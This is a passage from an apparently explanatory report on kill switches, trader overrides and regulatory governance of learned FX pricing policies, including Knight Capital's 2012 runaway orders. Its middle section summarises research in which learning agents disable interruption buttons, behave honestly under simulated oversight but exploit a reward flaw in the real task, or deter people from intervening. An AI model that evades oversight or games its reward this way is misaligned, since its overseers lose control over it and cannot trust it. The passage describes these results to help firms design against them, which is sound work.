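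Heartbeats can confirm that a connection is working, but they don't measure the quality of the prices sent over it. In the example with the wrong sign, every heartbeat would have arrived on time. If the policy freezes but the gateway, the program that connects the desk to the venue, keeps running, the gateway goes on sending heartbeats while old quotes stay in the market. To prevent this, the desk can add a second heartbeat between the policy and the gateway, and have the gateway withdraw the quotes if that heartbeat stops.

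Unplugging the network cable works as a kill switch only if cancel-on-disconnect is active for that connection and covers all the orders on it. Otherwise, staff can no longer cancel the remaining orders themselves and must ask the venue to do it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker-dealer that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems sent a large number of unintended orders to the market, and Knight took about 45 minutes to stop them. The system was conventional software with no learned policy, but Knight's staff faced the same task of stopping a machine whose behaviour they did not understand. The SEC's account comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings about its conduct.

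The system, called SMARS, routed orders to the market, sending out child orders until the customer's parent order was complete. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop at the right number. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. Activating it after that would have set off an endless stream of child orders.

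In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would handle retail investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time. It began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

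On the morning of the launch, starting at 8:01, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The fault was still in place when the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg. For 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS.

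Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or generate an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, including both purchases and short sales, and would have passed $2 million within the first second if they grew at a steady pace.

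The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. They searched for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the reused flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

A desk with a faulty policy might well go back to the previous version, as is normal after a bad software release. This is safe only if the inputs still have the same order, units and meaning as when the firm trained that version. If an update has changed the inventory figure from euros to millions of euros, the old policy will treat a €40 million position as €40. Stopping all new orders first would give staff time to check the inputs.

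Knight ended up with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute SMARS kept trading. If the loss had grown evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. This estimate is rough because Knight's own trades moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

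According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they exceeded their profit and loss limits, but it was at the wrong level for this fault. A switch for any single trading strategy would have been no better, since nobody at Knight was knowingly running Power Peg. Knight needed a switch at the point where orders left SMARS for the market.

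Knight had also missed an earlier chance to look for such gaps. In October 2011, one of its market-making desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes after a weekend drill, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then changed that system so that it would stop quoting after a trade, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised the firm for preventing only an exact repeat.

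The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its emergency procedures and the link between its capital thresholds and its orders. The trading loss was almost 40 times the penalty, so Knight already had a much stronger financial reason than the fine to be able to stop trading quickly.

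### The cost of stopping

Knight's staff waited far too long, but a desk that stops at every odd price also loses money. Suppose stopping costs C whether or not there is a real fault. If the fault is real, waiting while staff investigate costs L. When the probability of a real fault is p, waiting costs pL on average, so the desk should stop if:

p > C / L

If stopping costs $30,000 and an unchecked fault would cost $100,000, the desk should stop once it thinks the chance of a real fault is above 30%. For a fault as large as Knight's, even a stop costing $5 million would have been the better choice at a probability of just over 1%. But the desk doesn't know L, the loss from an unchecked fault, when it has to decide. A fast system with no working position limit can lose a huge amount, which is a reason to stop it on weaker evidence than a slow system inside tight limits.

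Part of C is lost income. If a desk earns $200 each time it buys a million euros from one client and sells them to another, and normally does this 100 times an hour, it loses $20,000 for each hour it is stopped. Another part is the risk on the inventory, which the desk can no longer reduce by skewing its quotes. If it was relying on clients to take the position, as most large currency dealers do, it now has to pay other dealers to take it.

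When a kill switch stops a bank's pricing system, clients lose a source of prices. In a calm market they can go to another bank, but a stop is more likely in a turbulent one, when other dealers may also be pulling back. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity (the ability to trade without moving the price much) and as a link between fragmented markets. When such a firm stops, investors may find it harder to trade even on venues where the fault never appeared.

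Some market makers have also agreed with a venue to keep quoting. ESMA notes that EU law requires them to have systems and controls that let them fulfil this agreement at all times. The agreement may excuse them during a technical failure, but the desk should know the terms before an incident, including whom to notify. A fallback that quotes a wide but permitted spread can keep the firm within its agreement while the learned policy is off.

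A desk can reduce the cost by stopping only part of its activity. It might quote smaller sizes, or stop buying but keep selling. In the example with the wrong sign, however, blocking purchases would not have reduced the position much, because the policy had also set its selling prices too high and few clients would have bought the euros.

### Prices streamed directly to clients

Article 12 doesn't cover a price on a client's screen, because no exchange has received it or can cancel it. Spot FX is also largely outside RTS 6. A bank that streams currency prices to clients therefore has to build this part of the kill switch itself, and has no venue as a backup.

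The bank has to stop sending new prices and withdraw the last ones on every connection. A client with a slow connection may still see the old price for a moment and try to trade on it. Dealers that use "last look", a short period in which they can check a client's request before accepting or rejecting it, can refuse requests that arrive after the stop. If the quotes are firm, the bank may have to honour every trade that a client accepts before the price expires.

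Firm quotes can leave a bank with a larger position than orders on an exchange can. An exchange order to buy €1 million can trade only once. But if a bank is streaming a firm price for €1 million to 50 clients when it presses the kill switch, and they all sell before the price expires, the bank buys €50 million. This is unlikely if the price is sound, but much more likely if it is obviously too high.

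Last look reduces that risk by passing some of it to clients, who may think they have traded when they have not. A bank that rejected only loss-making requests could also be accused of using a technical fault as an excuse. Rejecting every request that arrives after a set cut-off time, including those profitable to the bank, would be fairer. Staff should then call clients with disputed requests, because a client who thought the trade was complete may already have hedged it elsewhere.

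The bank's hedging orders, unlike its client prices, often go to trading venues, so a full stop uses two separate mechanisms. If the bank cancels its hedging orders first and its client prices keep streaming for another ten seconds, clients can add to a position that the desk can no longer reduce. Withdrawing the client prices first avoids this, and a separate switch for the hedging orders lets traders keep hedging until the position is gone.

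## Human override and its effect on a learning system

A trader who distrusts a policy's prices can often correct them without stopping the policy. But if the firm later trains the policy on that day's records, the policy also learns from the trader's corrections.

### Changing quotes while trading continues

LiquidityFinder lists spread, skew, refresh rate and size as the main considerations in a market maker's pricing, and a trader can override any of them. Tools for manual override existed before learned policies. KX, a software supplier, advertises mark-ups that a dealer can set by hand for each instrument, contract length and customer tier.

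| Override | What it changes | Effect on what the policy observes next | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all spreads | Both quotes move away from their centre | Fewer trades, so client demand looks weak | The multiplier and the spread before it |
| Force a skew | Both quotes move up or down together | Inventory moves towards the trader's target | The size of the shift and the policy's own skew |
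| Cap the size | The largest amount a client can trade at the quoted price | Inventory changes more slowly | The cap and the size the policy proposed |
| Quote one client or currency pair by hand | The policy's price for that client or pair | Inventory includes trades the policy did not price | Both prices |
| Switch to the fallback | Every quote | All new results come from the fallback | The quotes the policy would have sent, if it is still running |

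All five act on the policy's outputs. A trader could also force a skew through an input, by entering a holding €20 million above the actual one. This is riskier because the false figure may also change the spread and the hedges.

Even a simple spread multiplier can go wrong. Suppose the market price of the euro is 1.1000 and the policy, which wants to sell, bids 1.0997 and offers at 1.0999. Tripling the spread around the centre of those quotes gives 1.0995 and 1.1001. But if the software triples each quote's distance from the market price, the bid becomes 1.0991 and the offer 1.0997. The spread is the same, but the desk now sells euros 3 pips below the market just when the trader wanted more protection.

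The policy may also have already reacted to the volatility that prompts a trader to step in. FX Markets' *Automated market-making tested by intraday FX vol* reports that some dealers think pricing algorithms may be amplifying sudden currency moves, because the algorithms respond to volatility and limit the risk they take on. If a policy has already widened its spread from 2 pips to 4, a trader who applies a multiplier of three gets a spread of 12 pips. If the trader meant to triple the original spread, a minimum spread of 6 pips would have done so.

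For every step, the log should record what the policy observed, the action it proposed, the action actually taken, and the result. For every override, it should also record who made it, when it began and ended, and why. The reason matters because a trader who widens spreads before an election is making a different judgement from one who thinks the policy is faulty.

The log should also include the periods when nobody intervened. *MILE* (2025), a study of robots that learn from human corrections, records all of a robot's activity and models when people choose to step in. An hour without an override suggests that the trader accepted the quotes, but only if the trader was watching.

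### Safe interruptibility

Robotics researchers often train on interventions deliberately. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes methods that copy human corrections and others that treat the start of an intervention as a penalty. *Q-OIL* (2026) guides exploration by adding a bonus to the estimated value of the steps in which interventions occur. A trading firm could accidentally train on its overrides by feeding a day's records into the next version of the policy.

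Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), asked how to keep a program from learning to avoid or seek overrides, which they call interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing. An outdoor trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

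Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the program's behaviour, and not as something that happens in its environment. The chance of each action in a given state is then:

chance of the action = θI × its chance under the override + (1 − θI) × its chance under the policy

I is 1 if someone has called for an interruption and 0 if nobody has, though it can also lie in between. θ is the probability that the program obeys the call. A program is safely interruptible if, under any pattern of interruptions, the policy it learns eventually performs as well as the best possible policy would if nobody interrupted again. The definition also requires θ to rise towards 1, so that the program eventually obeys every call.

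Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, a closely related method, is not. Q-learning corrects each estimate using the best action available in the next state, whereas Sarsa uses the action actually taken there, even if a person forced it.

Suppose a policy can choose a quote that will take the desk into a high-inventory state. Continuing from there is worth 10, but half the time a trader forces a sale worth −2. A safer route that keeps inventory low is worth 6. Both methods start with an estimate of 8 for entering the high-inventory state and use a learning rate of 0.1. There is no immediate reward and no discounting.

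If the trader does nothing, both methods raise their estimate to 8 + 0.1 × (10 − 8) = 8.2. If the trader forces a sale, Sarsa lowers its estimate to 8 + 0.1 × (−2 − 8) = 7.0. Q-learning still raises its estimate to 8.2, because continuing remains the best action in that state whatever the trader does.

After many visits, Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, so it takes the safer route. Q-learning's estimate approaches 10, so it keeps entering the high-inventory state. If the trader intervenes with probability p, Sarsa's estimate settles around 10 − 12p, which is below the safer route's value of 6 when p is greater than 1/3.

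A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When updating its estimate, the program draws the next action from its own policy instead of using the one the trader forced. In the example, its estimate would then also approach 10.

This protection can reduce earnings. If the trader keeps intervening half the time, the Q-learning policy earns an average of 4 per visit when another route would earn 6. Whether it should switch routes depends on why the trader intervenes. If the position is dangerous, the figure of 10 was wrong from the start because the reward left out a risk. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has chosen a correct reward, but traders often intervene because the reward leaves something out.

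### Which methods respond to overrides

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two neural-network methods on a small grid. The program had to reach a goal through a corridor where it had a 50% chance of being halted for the rest of the episode. It could take a longer path to press a button that disabled the interruption. After a million training steps, A2C, an actor-critic method, had learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored it.

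Rainbow did so only because Leike and colleagues had changed their code to train it on the action that actually took place. In the trading example, suppose the log records that the policy continued when the trader in fact forced a sale. The program would then average the −2 into its estimate for continuing, which would fall from 10 towards 4. This one wrong field in the log would make Q-learning avoid the state, as Sarsa does.

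A setting that many Q-learning systems use to speed up training can also have a similar effect. It adds together the rewards from several steps, which may include a person's actions, before using an estimate of later rewards. Leike and colleagues turned this setting off because, in another of their tests, a three-step version soon began to respond to changes in its later actions.

Whether a learning method ignores overrides depends on the exact objective that training pursues. It had been expected to depend on whether the method is "on-policy" (it learns about the policy it is following, like Sarsa and A2C) or "off-policy" (it can learn about a different one, like Q-learning). *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this distinction is unreliable, because a modified version of Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides.

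They built a test in which a program chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the real task, it earns 2 for honest work and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, it earns 0 and 1. Before the real task goes ahead, a supervisor runs the policy in simulation, and if it exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task at a reward of −3. Three kinds of behaviour emerged, each in all 100 training runs:

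- Q-learning and the modified Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor caught them.
- Standard Sarsa chose the simulated task, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw there.
- An evolutionary method, which judges a whole policy by its total reward, behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task.

Langlois and Everitt argue that the first result may be the best of the three, despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious. The third result should worry a trading firm most, because firms also test policies in simulation before releasing them. A policy would need some way to distinguish a test from live trading, but an unrealistic simulator could easily provide one.

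### Conditions a trading desk cannot meet

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from any other, and requires the program to keep trying every action in every state forever. A trading desk cannot let the program explore that freely with real clients, especially when the desk holds a large position in a falling market.

The condition on θ is even harder to accept. If a trader always intervened in the high-inventory state, the program would never learn the value of continuing. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the program ignore some interruptions while it learns. One of their schedules sets θ at 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state, so the program would ignore one interruption in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. No firm could use such a stop button on live orders. The firm would have to get the missing experience from a simulator,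 and the estimate of 10 would be only as accurate as the simulator.

Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe. These methods include A2C and the actor-critic program that Cheridito and Weiss trained to make markets. The most reassuring theorem therefore covers a method that recent trading research has partly moved away from.

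### Several learners on one desk

A desk might use one learned policy for quotes and another for hedges. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) proves that overrides can distort learning when more than one policy is learning, even if each uses Q-learning.

In their counterexample, two programs each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. Suppose the second program prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time, so it chooses 0 in 10% of rounds. When the first program chooses 0, it earns the reward 10% of the time. If an operator forces the second program to choose 1 half the time, that figure falls to 5%. The first program learns that 0 has become less valuable, although nobody interfered with its choice. Similarly, a quoting policy could learn to avoid large clients because a trader kept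 overriding the hedges that followed those clients' trades.

With several learners there may be no single best policy to compare against, so El Mhamdi and colleagues changed the definition. Overrides must let every program keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, and must not affect how a program updates its estimates after a given state and action. Programs can meet this standard if they see each other's actions. If they see only their own, they need a signal whenever someone overrides any of them, and they must all leave that step out of their training.

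El Mhamdi and colleagues also describe how learners could discourage a person from intervening at all. In their example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road, and the passenger in the front car often brakes, which slows both cars. The car behind learns to follow so closely that this passenger is afraid to brake. A trading desk could face a similar problem if its quoting policy habitually held so much inventory that traders hesitated to stop the hedging policy.

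### How to treat overridden periods

The obvious remedy, deleting every session that contains an override, can make a risky action look better than it is. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which the risky action is worth 1/3 and the alternative 1/2, before discounting. Interruptions happen only when the risky action turns out badly, so deleting the interrupted episodes makes it appear to be worth 2/3.

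Suppose a quoting style earns 10 in half of all sessions and would lose 14 in the other half, when the market trends, for an average of −2. If traders step in whenever a trend appears and the firm deletes those sessions from the training data, the style will appear to average 10. The next version of the system will then choose it over a safer style that averages 6, and traders will have to intervene more often.

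El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that dropping overridden steps works if the decision to interrupt does not depend on the outcome of the step. A trader who always takes over at 4 p.m. meets this condition, but one who takes over after seeing a loss does not.

A better approach is to divide the session at the override. For example, a trader might take control from step 201 to step 240 of a 300-step session.

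1. Steps 1 to 199 enter the training data as usual.
2. At step 200, the firm keeps the reward earned so far and uses the program's estimate of the best action available next. The results of the trader's actions stay out of the calculation.
3. Steps 201 to 240 carry a label. The firm can leave them out, or use them to learn what a forced sale costs, provided that the log shows what the trader did.
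4. Training resumes at step 241, with a note that the trader's actions produced the starting inventory.

This keeps the losses that led up to the override, which deletion would have hidden, but it cannot show what would have happened without the override. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to continue the episode in simulation after an interruption, though for a market maker the simulated client responses would only be guesses.

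Permanent limits may need the opposite treatment. If a cap will always block orders above €5 million, the firm may want the policy to plan around it. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can achieve this by recording the action the program proposed and treating what followed as the environment's response. A policy trained this way learns that proposing an €8 million order achieves nothing. For a temporary override, the designer needs to record the action that was actually sent, so the log has to show which kind of intervention occurred.

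### Avoiding the risk or avoiding the alarm

A firm may want its policy to learn from traders' reactions. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robots using only a reward of −1 for the step before a person intervened and 0 for every other step. They argue that people find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. A driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision teaches a car little about good braking, but shows that it should not have got into that position. On average, their method performed two to three times as well as the best method that copied the person's corrections.

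Training a policy to avoid human interventions relies on people intervening more often when the policy is doing badly, and it can fail when they intervene only in a few obvious cases. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor stopped it only for descending too fast near the ground. A program trained purely to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. A market maker would do the equivalent by quoting so wide that clients never trade.

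Pronovost and colleagues got better results by also penalising the program for departing from an earlier policy that already had some skill at the task. A trading firm could use the last version it approved as that earlier policy. The penalty would discourage the extremely wide quotes, but it would not stop a policy from settling just below the level at which traders react.

Suppose each extra million euros of inventory adds 1 to the expected reward, and a trader steps in whenever inventory reaches €30 million. If the only penalty is 20 for each intervention, the best position for the policy, in whole millions, is €29 million. If the reward instead includes a penalty of 0.05q² for an inventory of q million, the best position is €10 million, regardless of the trader's threshold. The firm should therefore find out what risk worried the trader and include it in the reward, so that the policy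 is rewarded for reducing it long before anyone steps in.

Inventory that clusters just below €30 million after retraining would be a warning sign, but the desk has to compare versions carefully. The LessWrong user rmoehn tested whether interrupting a program when its cart crossed a line made it keep the cart further to the left, and at first counted every step the cart spent short of the line. An uninterrupted cart could cross the line, come back and add more steps to the count, while an interrupted one added none after its first crossing. The extra steps made the uninterrupted cart look less biased towards the left, so even a program that ignored interruptions could seem to have learned from them. When rmoehn stopped both counts at the first crossing, it was no longer obvious that interruptions pushed the cart to the left. A desk could likewise compare versions using only the part of each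 session before inventory first reaches the alarm.

### Frozen policies and retraining

Orseau and Armstrong point out that the problem disappears if a firm allows interruptions only after training a policy. A policy that is frozen between updates meets this condition during that time. An override at 10:00 changes the inventory the policy receives as input at 10:05, but not how it responds to a given inventory. The firm also has time to mark the override in its records before the next training run.

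Past overrides can influence a policy when it is retrained, even if the firm trains only in a simulator, because the firm will probably base the simulated clients on real ones. Suppose a trader widens the spread from 2 pips to 6 for an afternoon and most clients stop trading. If the log records the 2 pips that the policy proposed, instead of the 6 that clients were quoted, the simulator will model clients as rejecting tight prices.

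Small effects can also accumulate. If traders' overrides led each weekly version, on a schedule like Nasdaq's, to hold 2% less inventory than the one before, the desk would hold about 65% less after a year. Each version would differ little from the last, so a firm should also compare new versions with a fixed one from months earlier.

No bank, broker or exchange appears to have reported that a live trading system learned to avoid its traders' overrides. The evidence for this effect comes from proofs, toy problems and robotics, so it remains a theoretical concern for trading. A firm that trains on live records could test for it by training one version of its system on the raw log and another on the log with overridden periods properly marked. It could then compare the two versions' quotes at inventories just below the level where traders usually step in.

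## Approval, monitoring and responsibility inside the firm

When a firm retrains a pricing policy, someone has to decide whether the new version may quote to clients. A person who built the policy, or whose bonus depends on its profits, has a reason to approve it, so regulators expect banks to divide the decision among people with different interests. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) describes this division in two statements. SS5/18 (PRA, 2018) covers algorithmic trading, and *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23; PRA, 2023) covers models of every kind.

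### One model's path through a bank

Suppose a UK bank wants a learned policy to set its spread and skew in the spot euro-dollar market. The table combines the two statements and applies them to this policy. The PRA doesn't list limited release as a separate step, but it expects banks to record any restrictions they attach to an approval.

| Step | Evidence | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A stated purpose, a named owner and a rating for importance and complexity | Desk management, under the bank's own rules |
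| Validation | Tests of the data, design and results by people who did not build the policy | Validators advise, and the bank's approval body decides |
| Approval | Completed tests, working limits and a kill switch | Trading, risk management and other control functions, each for the risks it covers |
| Limited release | Results with a few clients and small positions | Risk management, which can keep the restrictions in place |
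| Monitoring | Performance against set thresholds, alerts and overrides | The trader can stop the policy, and risk management can restrict it |
| Change | A comparison of the old and new versions | The same functions as at approval |
| Retirement | A recorded date and proof that the policy can no longer trade | Risk management, if the desk wants to keep a policy that no longer works |

The proposal should state a purpose that validators can test the policy against, such as "Earn at least as much from the spread as today, with average inventory below €10 million" rather than "Improve our pricing". Validators can also compare a specific purpose with the reward that the developers plan to use and identify any conflict between them.

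Validators should have no stake in whether the bank approves the model. The PRA suggests using separate reporting lines or pay incentives to ensure this. It also wants banks to compare a model with a "challenger", an alternative that does the same job. For a market maker, the classical formula is an obvious choice, because the complexity of a learned policy is hard to justify if it cannot beat the formula.

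Testers must also document material differences between the test environment and live trading. For a learned policy, the most important difference is usually the simulator's assumptions about clients. The bank should also record the model's operating boundaries, which are the range of data used to develop it. If the training data covered annual volatility between 4% and 12%, the desk then has a documented reason to switch to its fallback when volatility exceeds 12%.

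The PRA expects each relevant function to sign off the risks it covers, in both normal and severe but plausible conditions, before the bank approves a model. The policy also needs controls on stale data, message rates, order and position sizes, and exposure to each client or trading partner. The kill switch must have both manual and automatic triggers, and only people the bank has named may restart trading. The bank must also check periodically how quickly the switch works.

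The bank might then release the policy to a tenth of its clients for four weeks, with an inventory cap of €5 million. This would show how ordinary clients respond, but probably not how the policy performs in a crisis. If four of the year's 250 trading days are turbulent and they fall at random, a 20-day release has a 72% chance of missing all of them, and a six-week test like ING's has a 62% chance. Approval after a calm trial should therefore leave some restrictions in place.

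### Two people watching different things

Once the policy is live, EU rules require both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor it. ESMA doesn't consider the head of a trading desk independent, because the traders report to that person. It also excludes IT departments, because they lack the power to challenge a trader.

The distinction matters most while the policy is making money. Suppose its daily profit rises from $20,000 to $35,000 while its average inventory doubles. The trader may consider the policy a success, but the risk function should notice that it is taking twice the risk the bank approved. Under SS5/18, the risk function must have the authority to impose further limits, even if the desk objects.

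The bank should also study the trader's overrides. The PRA counts them among "post-model adjustments", which are changes people make to a model's output to allow for its weaknesses. It expects banks to justify each adjustment, have it independently reviewed, and set a trigger for further investigation if it stays in place too long. Repeated adjustments may point to a flaw in the design. For example, if 18 of the 20 overrides in a quarter widened the spread just before US economic data came out, the policy probably needs the release calendar as an input.

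These expectations suit a monthly estimate of loan losses better than a spread that a trader widens for ten minutes. No reviewer could examine each trading override before it takes effect. A desk could instead agree in advance which overrides a trader may use and for how long, then have someone outside the desk review the log every week.

Retiring an algorithm needs similar care. The PRA expects a bank to keep an inventory that shows which algorithms are live and when it retired the others, but recording a retirement doesn't disable the algorithm. Knight Capital's Power Peg code could still trade nine years after the firm stopped using it. A bank should remove a retired policy's connection to the market, even if it keeps a copy offline to compare with later models.

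### What can be deterministic in a trained policy

Simon Bevan called ING's approval process "very deterministic". He may have meant that the procedure followed fixed steps, or that the model always responds to the same conditions in the same way. A frozen policy can be this consistent unless it draws its actions at random, as Cheridito and Weiss's market maker does. To get repeatable quotes from a policy that does, a bank would have to save the random numbers or replace the draw with a fixed choice.

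A repeatable policy is easier to investigate. If a client complains about a price, staff can reproduce the quote by feeding the recorded inputs into the version that was live at the time. They can also confirm that a proposed correction would have changed the quote.

A model's training is harder to repeat than its quotes, because the result can depend on the random starting point. The PRA wants documentation that would let a qualified outsider reproduce a model's parameters. For a learned policy, the bank would have to keep the training data, the code, the simulator and the random starting values. Without these, it could not rebuild the model, even though it could still reproduce the model's past quotes.

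A repeatable policy can still be hard to predict. The PRA says that model risk is higher when people find it hard to anticipate the output from the input, and it lists results that are hard to reproduce as another source of risk. Suppose a policy quotes a spread of 2 pips with an inventory of €9.9 million and 5 pips with €10.1 million. It would make the same jump every time, but the desk might discover this only when its inventory crossed €10 million. Validators can search for such jumps by changing one input at a time, but they cannot test every combination, since 20 inputs with ten possible levels each would produce 100 billion billion cases.

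Determinism also doesn't make a quote sensible. Knight's faulty router, for example, followed its instructions exactly. If ING's approvers relied mainly on the model's consistency and documentation, they had good reason to think they could reconstruct its decisions, but they would have needed other evidence, such as tests in turbulent markets, to conclude that those decisions were safe.

### When retraining creates a new model

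ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. Firms must approve each material change, record it with the time it was made, and test the algorithm afterwards. Retraining would almost always seem to qualify, because firms retrain a policy to change its behaviour.

But in its list of examples, ESMA describes retraining only as a reason to consider testing again. A firm could take this as permission to skip the test after a routine update. That would be hard to defend if the update then caused a loss, because ESMA's definition depends on what a change may do, however routine it is.

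A bank that retrains every week cannot repeat six weeks of testing each time. It can run a shorter automatic test on every version and save the full review for larger changes, but then it matters how the bank measures those changes. Suppose a full review is due whenever the average spread in stressed markets moves by more than 0.5 pips. The last fully tested version quoted 6 pips, and each weekly update takes off 0.2. The third update triggers a review if the bank compares it with the last fully tested version, but no update ever does if the bank compares each version only with the previous week's.

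If the bank compares each version with the one before, it never orders a review, and after ten weeks the stressed spread has fallen to 4 pips. If it compares each version with the last fully tested one, the third update triggers the review because the total change has reached 0.6 pips. ESMA warns about this accumulation, which can happen without anyone trying to avoid a test. The PRA warns about staff deliberately splitting a significant change into smaller ones that receive less rigorous testing.

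The bank also has to measure stressed markets separately, because an overall average can hide a serious change in them. If stressed markets make up 2% of the test data, a fall there from 6 pips to 4 lowers the overall average by only 0.04 pips.

For models that adapt by themselves, the PRA asks firms to test material changes that build up over time and to compare the model's outputs before and after those changes with actual outcomes. This is straightforward for a price forecast. For a pricing policy, firms can use the comparison to see where the two versions differ, but they can only see how clients respond to the new quotes through a limited release.

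A policy that learns while it trades has no new version to approve each week. The bank could save a copy every evening, run it through the same tests, and allow trading the next day only if it passes. Without this check, the people who signed the original approval will soon be responsible for a model they have never reviewed.

### Changes that leave the policy untouched

A bank can also change how a policy behaves without retraining it. ESMA's list includes new instruments and venues, replacement data feeds, and changes to risk limits, alerts and kill-switch logic. Suppose the bank raises the inventory cap from €20 million to €40 million. The parameters stay the same, but the policy can now reach positions it has never held in live trading. The validators should check how it quotes at €30 million before the new cap takes effect.

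Changes to the kill switch can be just as important. A desk might alter the switch so that it withdraws client prices but lets hedging orders continue. If the learned policy has access to the hedging route, it could keep trading after someone activates the switch. A test of the policy alone would miss this, because the fault lies in the connection between the two systems.

The PRA expects a separate inventory of risk controls that shows each control's current setting and who may change it. Someone independent of the developers should review it at least once a year. Such a review would have given Citigroup at least one chance to ask why its loosened price control was still in place, although a reviewer who checked only that the entry was accurate might not have questioned the setting.

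### Models from a supplier

Nomura bought its bond-pricing system from SparkCognition, and many smaller firms would also have to buy theirs from a supplier. Under EU rules, a firm that uses a supplier's algorithm remains fully responsible for it. If one firm generates the orders and another executes them, ESMA treats the executing firm as also engaging in algorithmic trading, so it has its own duties under RTS 6.

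A firm that uses a supplier's algorithm needs to be able to stop it without the supplier's consent, and needs access to data, test documents and records. ESMA accepts that the firm may not control every part of the supplier's system and can cover some technical requirements by contract. The firm is still responsible to the regulator if the supplier breaks that contract.

The contract for a learned policy should also cover retraining. If the supplier updates the model overnight, the desk may start the morning with a version that nobody at the bank has tested. The bank could insist on notice of every update, the right to refuse it, and access to the previous version. Access to the previous version is less useful if the update also changes the inputs, because the old model may no longer work with them.

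The PRA expects banks to satisfy themselves that suppliers' models have been validated to the same standard as their own. This can be difficult when the supplier keeps its code or training data secret. The bank can still test the policy's outputs and enforce limits from outside, but it may never learn what the reward function included. That is a reason to set tighter limits on a bought policy than on one the bank built itself.

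### Explaining AI under EU rules

Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the directive behind it, specifically addresses AI, so ESMA applies two existing requirements to it. Firms should cover their use of AI in the annual self-assessment and be able to explain it to their compliance staff, who need at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work.

The self-assessment covers RTS 6 article by article. The risk management function is primarily responsible for it, internal audit reviews it where applicable, and senior management approves it. This gives people outside the trading desk a yearly chance to question a learned policy, but that is of limited help with a model that changes every week.

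ESMA concludes that trading systems and algorithms "should be explainable" but doesn't say how detailed the explanation has to be. A bank could explain what its system observes and controls, what the reward includes and which limits apply, but it would struggle to explain why a neural network chose a spread of 2.3 pips instead of 2.5. FMSB accepts that firms may have to judge such models by their results. The two positions are compatible if compliance staff need to understand only the system's role and limits, but not if they need a reason for every quote.

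The EU's AI Act adds little for now. ESMA says that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently among the high-risk uses, which carry the strictest obligations of any uses the Act permits, though the list is reviewed every year. Disclosure duties can apply if a system is meant to interact directly with people. They would probably cover a chatbot that negotiated with clients but not a policy that sends prices to another firm's software. Firms still have to build any requirements that do apply into their governance of trading algorithms.

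### Who answers for the policy

UK rules assign responsibility to named senior managers. The PRA expects a firm's management body to identify who is responsible for algorithmic trading and to record the role in that person's statement of responsibilities. In SS1/23, it sets a similar expectation for model risk and says the role should go to the most senior person responsible for the risks that models create. UK regulators can take action against a senior manager personally for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

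A learned pricing policy falls into both areas, so two senior managers may be responsible for it, such as the head of markets and the chief risk officer. Below them are the owners of the algorithm, the model, its limits and the kill switch. The PRA says that appointing a senior manager does not relieve model owners, developers and users of their own responsibilities.

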